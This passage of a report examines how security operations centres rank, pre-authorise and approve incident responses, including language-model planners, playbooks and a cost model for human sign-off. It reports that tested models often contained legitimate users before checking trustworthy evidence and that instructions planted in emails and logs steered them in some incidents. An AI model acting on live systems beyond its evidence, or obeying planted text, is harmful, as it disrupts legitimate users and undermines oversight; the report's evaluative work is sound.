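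The planner's costs and assumptions are explicit, so a SOC can inspect and change them. But someone has to supply them, and Booker and Musman chose the point values in the four-machine example somewhat arbitrarily. Their early tests of the file-server example used an attacker who always tries to cause damage as soon as possible, and a patient attacker might call for a different response. All the results come from simulations.

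### Language models that draft response plans

Language models can propose actions that nobody has listed in advance, but some of their proposals are useless or harmful. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, try to filter these out by simulation. They trained a fairly small model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. At each step, the model proposes three actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery.

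A recovery is complete when the plan has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored service. For one ransomware infection, the reference plan disconnects the server, searches for other infected machines, copies the disk, wipes it, upgrades all the servers and restores the data.

Across 25 incidents from public datasets, the method's average "recovery time" was 13.5, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of the three larger models tested. These figures count actions, not minutes, and include a penalty for unnecessary steps. Disconnecting a cable, which takes seconds, and upgrading every server, which may take weeks, each count as one action. The score is therefore a poor measure of disruption, which is half of the threshold rule.

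Without the simulations, the average rose to 20.9, so they did help. But the same model proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so a misunderstanding of the incident can affect both. If each proposal were independently useless 30% of the time, all three would be useless only 2.7% of the time. In the experiment, the error rate fell much more slowly than the theoretical limit as the number of proposals grew. Hammar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of simulations they ran per action.

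Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, add a way for the system to hold back. The model predicts how many further actions the recovery would need after each proposal, and the system measures how closely the predictions agree:

Consistency = exp(−0.9 × the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

If the three predictions are five, five and five, their consistency is 1 and the system proceeds. If they are five, five and six, their consistency is 0.82, below the threshold of 0.9. The system then gets feedback, either from an expert or by trying the action on a replica of the network, and generates new proposals.

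Hammar and colleagues set the limit using 100 cases in which the model's chosen action was useless. If future cases resemble these, at most 5% of useless choices will pass the check. However, the check compares predicted recovery lengths, not the actions themselves, so disconnecting one server and disconnecting the whole office could receive the same prediction and pass as consistent.

The new method reduced the average to 12.0 actions. Removing the option to hold back raised the share of useless actions from 2% to 6%. The system made 2.24 feedback requests on average, about half of them unnecessary. If a person has to answer these requests, the method saves planning effort but adds some checking work.

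*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combines a language model with a network planner. The language model first identifies likely attack techniques. The system tests these on a replica of the network to estimate how the attack could spread, and the planner uses the results to choose which machine to recover first. A machine that connects two infected parts of the network may be recovered before a more valuable but isolated one. The language model then writes commands for the chosen machine, and the system rejects any that fail on the replica.

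In three simulated attacks on five servers, this method recovered the network in about 90% of runs. Four much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered it in fewer than 75%. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to testing commands on the replica. The result is useful to anyone with an accurate replica, but it does not show that their small model writes better commands on its own. In a separate test, 128 of 150 actions the small model proposed made as much progress as the reference action. At that rate, all six actions in a plan would meet this standard only 39% of the time, assuming the actions are independent.

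Planning can also take too long. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. CrowdStrike reports that criminals take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond their first foothold, so most of that time would pass before anyone carried out the first action. AgentSOC took about half a second, but it only scored a few ready-made options.

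### What makes a ranking wrong

Most rankings depend on information that a SOC may not have. SCULI, a UK research project on large-scale infrastructure, observes that choosing a response "remains a largely human task". SOC staff usually do not design or run the systems they protect. Other teams often pass on knowledge about those systems without writing it down, so a computer can look unimportant simply because nobody has labelled it.

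Hidden dependencies can be even more misleading. In the earlier example, isolating the shared server prevents $150,000 of damage at a cost of $60,000. At a 60% chance of attack, the expected gain is $30,000. Suppose a warehouse also depends on the server, which raises the real cost of isolation to $200,000. Isolation would then lose money even if the attack were certain, but the software would still recommend it.

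Errors in p matter most for disruptive actions. If the software reports a 50% chance of attack but the true chance is 20%, isolating the server appears to gain $15,000 but actually loses $30,000 on average. Disabling the account, which costs $600, still gains about $17,500 on average at the true probability. A SOC that distrusts its probabilities can therefore still use them for cheap, reversible actions.

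Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested whether language models act only when the evidence justifies it. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents of up to 15 steps, in which an attacker continued to advance while the model investigated. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained legitimate users or systems as well:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a mistaken containment | Mistaken share of incidents with containment | Average step of first containment |
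|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated, meaning its willingness to act partly matched the evidence. Much of its advantage came from acting less often. When it acted, it made at least one mistake in 72% of incidents, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2. Across the models, 46–63% of containment actions came before the model checked trustworthy evidence about the target. Attackers could also influence the models by planting instructions in emails and logs, and the most effective kind succeeded in 15–25% of incidents.

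All four models now have successors, and Barnes did not test people on the same incidents. The scoring may also have favoured action. A correct containment added one point and a mistaken one subtracted half a point, so acting raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded a third. The same scoring applied to blocking a website and isolating a server. The score did not penalise missed containment, so it does not measure the harm from acting too late.

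A wrong guess about the type of attack can spoil a whole plan. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the planner used a language model's guesses to decide which machine to recover first. The model identified common stages of an attack well, but only 53% of its claims that an attacker was spreading between machines were correct, as were only 38% of its claims that an attacker had gained higher privileges.

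Training on past decisions adds another source of error. If analysts habitually isolate a laptop when they should disable an account, the model will learn to recommend isolation. It will then score well when tested against their records, and analysts who follow its advice will add more examples of the same mistake. ContextBuddy, the tool that suggests which evidence to read, has a similar risk because Singh and colleagues assume that the analysts it learns from behave rationally. Its training also rewards correct classifications, which offers some protection when the right answer is known.

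### What the evaluations measure

A system can do well at matching past analysts' decisions, succeeding in a simulation or improving outcomes in a working SOC without doing well at the other two. For example, Hammar and colleagues' 2025 method failed to complete the recovery in only 3% of cases when judged against plans that the researchers wrote themselves. When Gao and colleagues ran a version of it on their replica network, it failed in 35–50% of runs. Gao and colleagues' incidents were different and probably harder, but a plan can also read well and still contain commands that do not work.

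Simulations can leave out some of the time a plan takes. Gao and colleagues report that their method carried out its recovery actions 15.1% faster than the larger models. That figure excludes the time spent planning, running the language model and testing commands on the replica, which an analyst would also have to wait for, so the overall response could be slower.

Feedback from users is closer to real work but hard to interpret. Microsoft reports that 89% of user feedback on Copilot Guided Response was positive, based on whether users confirmed or dismissed a recommendation. The figure combines feedback on recommended actions, verdicts and similar incidents. A user can also confirm a recommendation that later turns out to be wrong.

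A search of the literature found no study that measured whether a ranked list of responses reduces the time or effort an analyst needs to decide. The closest studies tested something else:

- *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* measured the effect of Microsoft's Copilot as a whole. Response guidance was only one of its functions, alongside incident summaries and others.
- Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that Copilot reduced task time by 30% and improved accuracy by 35%. The participants were solving login and device problems, not choosing responses to attacks.
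- Bono's phishing trial measured how analysts judged emails and did not ask them to choose a response.

A ranked list could save effort by reminding an analyst of options and collecting the relevant facts. It could also add work, because the analyst has to check the probability, the value of the asset and the likely disruption behind each score. At the university SOC that used the Companion, analysts deleted a proposed action from 34 of 108 reports, so they often had to reject a recommendation as well as decide the case.

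In their 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues say that having an operator check every proposed action for errors would defeat the purpose of the tool. But they later advise having a human validate most of its actions before they are carried out, and they leave tests with working operators to future research.

A useful trial would give analysts the same evidence with and without a ranked list of options, and measure how long they take to choose a response. Some lists should rank a wrong action first, including advice to do nothing during a real attack. Analysts might defer to that advice, much as they deferred to wrong benign verdicts in the phishing trial.

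## Playbooks that authorise actions in advance

A recommended response has to wait for approval, and the person who can approve it may be asleep if the incident happens at night. A SOC can avoid this delay by granting permission in advance. Managers can pre-authorise an action, so that software or an analyst may take it without further permission whenever stated conditions hold. They can also give a named role, such as the on-call analyst, standing authority to take any action on a list. A playbook records these permissions and the steps to follow.

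### How fast attackers move

The usual argument for advance approval is that attackers now move too fast for defenders to seek approval during an incident. The FBI published *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* as part of Countershift, a 90-day campaign it launched on 30 November 2026. The guide collects several figures on attackers' speed, most of them from security firms.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The average covers only intrusions that spread to another system. A few slow intrusions can also pull it up, so the typical attacker may need less than 29 minutes.

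The FBI also gives 72 minutes as the time to data theft in the fastest quarter of one firm's cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure as 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 a year earlier. The firm drew on more than 750 major incidents, all of which had escalated until the victim's SOC called for help. The sample therefore excludes attacks that a SOC contained by itself and may over-represent attackers too fast for the SOC. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) dates the cases between October 2024 and September 2025, slightly earlier than the FBI's label of "2025" suggests.

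The FBI's other two figures are less relevant to approvals. The first is that in some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX, an AI tool that automates attacks, went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. But Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, notes that the FBI did not say in its announcement how common this was. The second, from Palo Alto Networks, is that attackers start scanning for a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement. A scan is not yet a break-in, and the main remedy is to patch the system or take it off the internet, so approving containment faster would do little to help.

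Even so, these times are short compared with the delays in an ordinary SOC. In Kohgadai's survey, the median wait and median investigation together take roughly 68 minutes (medians do not add up exactly), which is well past the 29-minute average and four minutes short of the 72-minute mark. If finding someone who can approve the response takes another half hour, the fastest attackers will already be taking data.

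Standing authority would save that half hour but none of the 68 minutes. An automatic action could save nearly all of the delay, if software can judge the evidence well enough. In the NCSA database break-in, the analyst cut off the server on recognising the attack, so slow approval was apparently not the problem. Only an automatic block, or an alarm that woke somebody, could have saved the hours before that.

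### The parts of a pre-authorised action

An instruction such as "isolate infected laptops" is too vague to approve in advance. It leaves open what counts as infected, whether the rule covers the chief executive's laptop, and who reconnects a laptop after a mistake. A workable version settles nine things, as in this made-up example:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the procedure | Endpoint software reports behaviour typical of ransomware |
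| Required evidence | What else must be true before anyone acts | The program has rewritten over 100 files in a minute and is not on the list of approved software |
| Permitted action | Exactly what the software or analyst may do | Cut all the laptop's connections except the one to the security team |
| Scope | Where the rule applies, and how often | Office laptops, at most ten an hour |
| Exclusions | What needs a separate decision | Laptops that control laboratory equipment |
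| Notification | Who hears about it, and how soon | The user and the on-call analyst, immediately |
| Expiry | When the action and the permission end | Review of each isolation after an hour; permission ends after six months |
| Reversal | Who can undo the action, and how | The on-call analyst, with one command |
| Named owner | Who answers for the rule | The head of workplace IT, with a deputy |

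A trigger only starts a check for the required evidence, so it can be sensitive. Software that acted on every trigger would mostly hit legitimate users. In the earlier worked example, a detector produced 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a separate check confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. About 89 true and 100 false alerts remain, so the share of actions aimed at real attacks rises from 1% to 47%. Under the threshold rule in the previous section, that is more than enough to justify disabling one account but barely enough to justify isolating a shared server. The check also has to be fairly independent of the detector, because if both rely on the same faulty log, they will make the same mistakes.

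The hourly limit protects the company from a faulty detector. If a bad update makes the detector flag all 3,000 company laptops, the software isolates ten and then calls a person. The limit would also slow the response to a real ransomware infection on 300 laptops, so the on-call analyst needs authority to lift it.

Exclusions create a gap that attackers can use, because the accounts and machines a company least wants to interrupt are often the most powerful ones. An exclusion should therefore name someone who can quickly decide whether to act, instead of just telling the software to leave the system alone.

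An automatic action also needs a time limit. The FBI advises giving each one a review time and deciding which protections can lapse on their own and which should stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. A block on an outside address can lapse after a day, since attackers change addresses and the blocked one may soon belong to someone harmless. A block on a stolen account should stay, because the attacker could otherwise wait for it to expire. The permission itself also needs an end date, because a rule written for last year's network may cut off something important on this year's.

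### A playbook for a taken-over account

Disabling an account may not remove an attacker who is already logged in. When an employee signs in, a central identity service typically checks the password and issues a token, which applications accept in place of the password. Many applications then open their own session and no longer check with the identity service. Once the SOC disables the account, the service issues no new tokens, but an application may accept the existing session until it expires. If sessions last eight hours and the SOC disables the account ten minutes after the attacker logs in, the attacker could still have access for nearly eight hours.

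The FBI therefore advises organisations to find out in advance who can block new sign-ins, who can revoke tokens, and who can end sessions already open in the application. The playbook below applies that advice to an ordinary employee's account. Its numbers and time limits are illustrative.

| Part | Employee account takeover |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The employee reports a sign-in or verification prompt they did not start, or a detection rule flags a successful sign-in from an unfamiliar device |
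| Evidence for automatic action | Both signs, for the same account, within 30 minutes |
| Evidence for action on standing authority | The employee's report alone, or the unfamiliar device plus one other suspicious sign that the analyst finds |
| Permitted action | Steps 1–4 below |
| Scope | Employee accounts only; the software may act on at most five an hour |
| Exclusions | Emergency administrator accounts, accounts that run software, and control-room accounts. The service owner or a named deputy decides within ten minutes |
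| Notification | The on-call analyst immediately; the employee by phone, because the attacker may be reading their email |
| Expiry | An analyst reviews the case within 30 minutes. The block stays until the analyst confirms that the attacker's access has ended. The permission lapses after six months unless the owner renews it |
| Reversal | The help desk restores access after confirming the employee's identity in person or on a phone number already on file |
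| Named owner | The head of identity systems; the SOC manager is the deputy |

Software carries out the first six steps below if the evidence is strong enough for automatic action. Otherwise, the on-call analyst starts them.

1. Block new sign-ins to the account.
2. Revoke the account's tokens, including the long-lived ones that applications use to renew access without a password.
3. End the sessions already open in every application on a prepared list, starting with email, file storage and finance.
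4. Remove any authentication method added in the past seven days, such as a newly registered phone.
5. Check that new sign-ins fail and that no application still shows an open session. If one does, call that application's administrator.
6. Save the sign-in and administrative records before newer entries overwrite them.
7. The analyst finds out where else the account signed in and what it changed, looking for new accounts, email-forwarding rules and passwords or keys that belong to software. The analyst disables any stolen keys, or asks the service owner first if a service depends on them.
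8. The help desk gives the employee a new password and authentication method and restores access. The analyst records whether the containment was right.

The software blocks new sign-ins before ending open sessions because an attacker with the password could otherwise sign back in within seconds. It also removes recently added authentication methods, since the attacker may have registered their own phone. The playbook requires an identity check before reversal because the attacker could ring the help desk and pretend to be the locked-out employee.

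The playbook carries an accepted risk of locking out legitimate users. An employee who is travelling with a new laptop and reports their own sign-in prompt by accident would meet both conditions and lose access at once, along with any unsaved work and perhaps half an hour. The FBI recognises that a mistaken block may interrupt important work, while an attacker can use every minute that a SOC spends checking. It gives an employee's report of an unexpected prompt as an example of a sign that may justify acting immediately.

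The FBI also suggests a test that needs little preparation. Someone signs in to a practice account and leaves the session open, and the responder then runs the containment. The test succeeds if new sign-ins fail, the open session ends and other users are unaffected. An organisation that pays an outside provider for containment can ask the provider to demonstrate the same test.

Testing on a practice account shows whether the action works, but not whether the rule picks the right accounts. To check the rule, a SOC could run it for a month in a mode that only records what it would have done, and have an analyst review each case. There may be no real account takeovers that month, so this would measure false alarms much better than missed attacks.

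### Instructions for junior staff and for software

Stevens and colleagues found in *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), a study of playbook usability, that playbooks often lack the detail junior staff need. If the third step above said only "end all sessions", a new analyst would have to work out which applications keep their own sessions, where to end them, and whom to call if that fails. An experienced analyst may know this already, but the person on duty at night may well be a junior. The junior analysts Kersten and colleagues observed often relied on assumptions when they had no procedure to follow.

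The missing detail matters more when analysts have standing authority, because an analyst who doesn't need permission has no approver to ask how to carry out the action and must rely on the playbook alone. Adding names, screens and phone numbers solves this, though someone then has to keep them up to date.

A playbook must be even more precise if software will run it, because software cannot reliably interpret a vague step. Most SOAR products have their own playbook format, so a playbook built in one may not run in another. Two open standards from the industry body OASIS address different parts of this problem.

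CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) describes a whole playbook as a structured file. The file lists the steps, the conditions for choosing between them, and what to do next if a step succeeds or fails. It also has fields for the playbook's author and validity dates, so it can record some of the ownership and expiry information in the account example.

OpenC2 describes a single command, which names an action and a target and can add details such as a duration. For example, a SOAR system could send a firewall a command to "deny" a network address for one hour, and the firewall would translate that into its own settings. A CACAO playbook can include OpenC2 commands among its steps. If the organisation later replaces the firewall with another that supports OpenC2, it can keep much of the playbook unchanged.

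Shared formats also let one organisation send another a playbook with steps for tasks such as ending a session. The recipient still has to fill in the details that only it knows, such as which accounts run its control room and who can make a decision at night.

### Choosing actions with little to regret

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a US research centre, developed a method for deciding which actions to approve in advance. It starts from the observation in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) that organisations already accept a great deal of automatic response. They let antivirus software remove files without seeing the evidence or the reasoning, yet many insist on reviewing the same kind of action when their own SOC proposes it. (This is not entirely inconsistent. An antivirus vendor can try out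 a rule on many customers' systems, while a SOC has only one network to learn from.)

An action is low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even when the suspicion behind it is wrong. The laboratory combines this with the expected benefit to give four quadrants:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Removing known malware, or locking an account after repeated failed logins. Organisations commonly automate these already | Dealing with a compromised website that the organisation depends on, or installing urgent patches. People should oversee these |
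| **Low benefit** | Blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted, or removing adware. This is the best place to add automation | Disruptive action against an unconfirmed threat. Analysts should investigate further |

Low-benefit actions can be good candidates for new automation. "Benefit" here largely reflects how certain the threat is, and an action that disrupts almost nothing is worth taking on a faint suspicion. These actions depend on local policy and on what each organisation uses, so vendors rarely perform them by default.

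Some of the examples are riskier than they look. An attacker can enter wrong passwords for hundreds of employees to make the automatic lock shut them all out. Automatic locking is low-regret only if the number of accounts it can lock is limited, or if each lock lifts after a few minutes.

Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, applies the method to indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and files that other organisations have linked to attacks. A SOC may receive far more of these than its analysts can check. Frick's procedure has software do most of the checking:

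1. Remove indicators that local rules identify as probable false positives.
2. Remove those that existing security tools already block.
3. Compare the rest with an allow list of addresses, websites, domains and files that the organisation is known to use. Any match goes to an analyst.
4. Search the organisation's records for past use of each remaining indicator. If no person or tool has ever used it, block it automatically.
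5. Check the others against logs, reputation services and local policy. Block those that meet the organisation's threshold and send the rest to an analyst.

Suppose a list of malicious addresses includes one that also hosts the company's payroll provider. The listing may be accurate, because an attacker can rent space on the same server, but blocking the address could stop people from being paid. The allow list therefore sends it to an analyst.

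In the laboratory's pilot work, up to 99% of the indicators that were not false positives had never appeared in the organisation's records, so software could block them at the fourth step. At that rate, only ten of every 1,000 such indicators would need further checks. But 99% was the best result, and at 90% there would be 100 to check.

The 99% is the share of blocks that are unlikely to disrupt anything, not the share of attacks they stop. An address that nobody has ever contacted poses no immediate problem, and many of these blocks will never matter. They are worth having mainly because the risk of disruption is so low.

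The effect on workload is also uncertain. Frick says that in the pilots, it was more efficient for analysts to review how the automatic blocking performed than to approve every indicator beforehand, but he gives no time figures. He also says many teams do not try to use indicators, because checking them takes so much effort. The procedure would give such a team more protection but would not save its analysts time, since they were not checking indicators before, and it would add some new cases for them to review.

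The fourth step depends on how far back the records go. If a company keeps 90 days of web logs, a tax website that its accountants use every April will look unused in September. The software could then block the site until someone complained. Frick therefore recommends making each block easy for staff to undo and reviewing the blocks regularly.

A SOC can often reduce the regret associated with an action. *Low-Regret Response Actions* (Watson and Hancock, 2018) suggests regularly asking analysts what they needed to know to tell whether an action was low-regret, then finding out whether the organisation already has that information. For instance, analysts may hesitate to isolate a computer because they cannot tell whether anything important runs on it. If the equipment register recorded this reliably, software could check the register and isolate ordinary desktops automatically, leaving decisions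 about important machines to a person.

Watson and Hancock also propose carrying out a response at regular intervals, even when there is no incident. Suppose a company rebuilds its public web server from a clean copy every Sunday. After a few months, it knows that the job takes four minutes and breaks nothing, so it can rebuild the server after a suspicious alert on a Wednesday with little risk of disruption. The routine also removes some intruders whom nobody has noticed.

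A narrower action can also be worthwhile at a lower chance of attack. Isolating the shared server in the previous section was worthwhile only above a 40% chance. Suppose the SOC instead blocks the server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses, which costs $2,000 if there is no attack and averts $50,000 of damage if there is one. Blocking becomes worthwhile at about 4%. An analyst would still have to follow up because the attacker might damage files on the server, but there would be less risk of data being stolen in the meantime.

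Some actions will remain disruptive whatever a SOC does. The laboratory recommends relying more on prevention in those cases, because a response that needs careful oversight will often come too late.

### What official bodies advise

The FBI divides decisions according to who makes them once an attack is under way:

| Who acts | Suitable actions | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Narrow, reversible protections | A test in which the protection takes effect, notifies someone, and the named person then undoes it |
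| The on-call responder, on standing authority | Disabling an account or restricting a remote connection, for example | A written list that the responder can find |
| The person with authority over the service | Anything that could interrupt an essential service | Written conditions for taking the service offline, and a named alternate |

Under the FBI's scheme, the responder can take actions in the middle category without waiting for anyone, whereas REGARD, the set of rules by Panigrahi and colleagues, requires a person to confirm each one.

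The service owner also writes down in advance when they would take the service offline. The FBI's examples include confirmed attacker control of the systems that run it, data theft in progress and a risk to safety. Shutting down completely is not always safest, and some industrial systems may do better in a restricted mode that admits only known users and approved networks. The FBI also asks organisations to map which systems, suppliers and business functions depend on the service. Such a map could have shown that the warehouse in the earlier example depended on the shared server.

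The FBI's speed figures show why a delay can be harmful, but not how often an automatic action would disrupt a legitimate user. An organisation needs its own estimate of that before deciding which actions belong in the first row.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives similar but shorter advice in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about ARTEX and similar tools. The agency tells organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. This would give those people standing authority, but the instruction does not extend to automatic response. CISA also recommends rehearsing playbooks for several situations, including stolen identities and leaked passwords or keys.

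According to CISA, the new tools let attackers work faster and pursue more targets, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. If so, many existing playbooks still describe the right actions, and their time limits and approval requirements for each step need the most revision.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more cautious about letting AI agents act. In its *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, for example when malware connects back to its controller, but defenders often have no comparable signal. A failed attack may also do the attacker little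 harm, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Taken literally, Chismon's argument would rule out the FBI's automatic protections, but it is strongest against an agent that chooses its own actions across a whole network. A narrow rule can have a fairly clear test of success, such as whether the stolen account's sessions have ended and customers can still pay their bills. Passing that test does not show that the attacker has gone, so an investigation still has to follow. A person is also accountable for the rule, having weighed the action when approving it rather than during an attack.

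The NCSC's own framework is compatible with this. Under it, the risk of automating an action depends on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one employee's sessions is low-risk by all five criteria. Changing the company's main firewall is riskier because it affects everyone and its effects can be hard to predict, even if an engineer can reverse the change in a minute. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports, and considers the safety of autonomous defensive actions an unsolved problem.

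Australian and US guidance on SOAR focuses more on the quality of the alerts that trigger a response. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR Platforms* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and partner agencies advise organisations to get accurate alerts from their SIEM before adding SOAR. They also warn that SOAR should not act against normal network activity or obstruct human responders. Putting accurate alerts first makes sense because SOAR responds to false alerts as quickly as to real ones. If a SOC connected playbooks to a detector with 1% precision, most of the automated responses would disrupt colleagues' legitimate activity.

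All of this advice assumes that an organisation has someone to write the playbook and someone to receive the notification. Two of the security practitioners quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) doubted that this is true of small organisations. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens said that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Harry Thomas of Frenos said that whoever gets the alert at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Both want the government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share.

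Advance approval could help such organisations more than most, since they have the fewest people to ask during an attack. It could also be riskier for them, because they may know less about how their systems depend on one another. The FBI suggests starting with one essential service and two protections already in use. After testing each protection, the organisation repeats an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to check that the service still works. A utility without night staff will probably have to pay a provider to respond after hours. The FBI advises asking that provider what it will contain on its own, what it will only report, and what it will never do without the utility's approval.

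## Human sign-off on automated actions

A playbook can pre-authorise only the actions that managers are willing to approve without seeing the case. For anything else, such as taking a payment service offline, the software or the analyst has to ask for approval during the incident, whether from the on-call analyst, a manager or the service's owner. Asking takes time, and the approver can be wrong too, so a SOC has to work out which actions benefit from sign-off.

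### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action before it happens, have a short period in which to veto it, or review it afterwards. The time limits here are illustrative:

| | Approval beforehand | Veto period | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Take the payment service offline | Isolate a shared server | Disable one employee's account |
| What the person sees | The proposed action, the evidence and the likely disruption | The same, with the time at which the software will act and a button to stop it | A record of what the software did, why, and what has happened since |
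| How long they have | No fixed limit, but the request goes to a deputy after ten minutes | Five minutes | 30 minutes for a first look, a week for a full review |
| If nobody answers | Nothing happens, and the attacker carries on | The software acts | The action stays in place until it expires or someone reverses it |

A veto period delays the action by the full five minutes even when everyone agrees with it, so the notice should also have a button for acting at once. Alternatively, the system can act immediately and let a person undo the action. This gives the attacker no extra time, but it works only for actions that someone can quickly reverse.

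Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss the same choice for military systems. They call approval beforehand "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Except when there is almost no time to decide, they prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged. They argue from general research on automation and do not test the two against each other.

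Many people call approval beforehand "human in the loop" and looser supervision "human on the loop", but "on the loop" has no settled meaning. Cowen and Williams use it for a person who controls only the planning. In ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, it means auditing the rules an AI system follows rather than its individual actions. Asking what a particular system does when nobody replies is safer than relying on the label.

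### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose the software is ready to act, and the SOC has to decide whether it should ask someone first. As in the earlier threshold rule, p is the probability that the attack is real, B is the net loss the action averts if it is, and D is the disruption if it is not. Asking adds four quantities:

- q, the chance that the approver stops a wrong action
- r, the chance that the approver refuses a right one
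- h, the loss for each minute of delay
- t, the wait in minutes

If there is no attack, asking saves D whenever the approver stops the action, which is worth qD on average. If the attack is real, asking loses all of B when the approver refuses, and ht when the approver agrees after a wait. The average loss is rB + (1 − r)ht. Weighting each side by its probability, asking pays when

(1 − p)qD > p[rB + (1 − r)ht].

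This leaves out the approver's own time. To continue the example of the three actions, let p be 0.9, B $90,000, h $500 and t 15 minutes. The phishing trial provides rough values for the approver: with the agent's verdict in front of them, Bono's analysts rejected 46% of its wrong malicious verdicts (q) and 12% of its right ones (r). The cost of asking is then the same for all three actions:

0.9 × (0.12 × 90,000 + 0.88 × 500 × 15) = $15,660

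| Action | Disruption if there is no attack (D) | Saving from asking (0.1 × 0.46 × D) | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one account | $600 | $28 | No |
| Isolate a shared server | $60,000 | $2,760 | No |
| Take a main service offline | $600,000 | $27,600 | Yes |

Only the service shutdown justifies asking for human approval. Of the $15,660 cost of asking, $9,720 comes from approvers refusing correct actions and $5,940 from waiting for their answers. Helping approvers recognise real attacks could therefore be worth more than getting them to answer faster.

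The answer depends heavily on p. The formula compares asking with acting at once, but when the evidence is weak, the alternative to asking is to do nothing. Asking is better than doing nothing when p(1 − r)(B − ht) exceeds (1 − p)(1 − q)D. Putting the two conditions together gives a range for each action:

| Action | Do nothing if p is below | Ask if p is | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
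| Disable one account | 0.4% | 0.4–1.6% | 1.6% |
| Isolate a shared server | 31% | 31–61% | 61% |
| Take a main service offline | 82% | 82–94% | 94% |

Sign-off is therefore useful when the case for acting is neither strong nor very weak. It can also lead the SOC to act more often. Without an approver, isolating the server is worthwhile only above 40%, so the SOC would do nothing between 31% and 40%, whereas with an approver it could ask for sign-off.

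The other numbers matter less in this example. At p = 0.9, asking about the service still saves more than it costs if the wait rises to 45 minutes, the approver catches only 27% of wrong actions, or the approver refuses 28% of right ones. Each case changes only one number. For the server, even a perfect approver would save $6,000 on average, but the delay would cost $6,750.

The borrowed values are still uncertain. The estimate of q comes from only 56 analysts, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Those analysts were judging emails, which is different from deciding whether to stop a service. A service owner may know much more than they would about the disruption, but much less about the attack. Assuming a constant loss per minute is also a simplification, because stopping an attacker just before they copy a database prevents far more harm than stopping them just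 after.

The threshold rule should also set the default for unanswered requests, because without a reply the SOC must again choose between acting and doing nothing. After 15 minutes the shutdown can avert only $82,500, which puts the threshold at 600,000 ÷ 682,500, or 88%. At p = 0.9 the software should go ahead, but few SOCs can estimate p to within two percentage points, so it would be wiser to have a deputy on call. If no reply is treated as a refusal, asking about the service is no longer worthwhile once about 36% of requests go unanswered.

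### How often people catch a tool's mistakes

Automation bias can lower q a great deal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Sign-off can prevent a SOC from acting on wrong advice, but it cannot prevent errors of omission, because an attack the tool did not detect produces no request to approve.

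In a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load, as described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The effect of time pressure is less certain. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, earlier results conflict and may depend on the task. An approver with 40 pending requests may therefore be a weaker check than one with a single urgent request.

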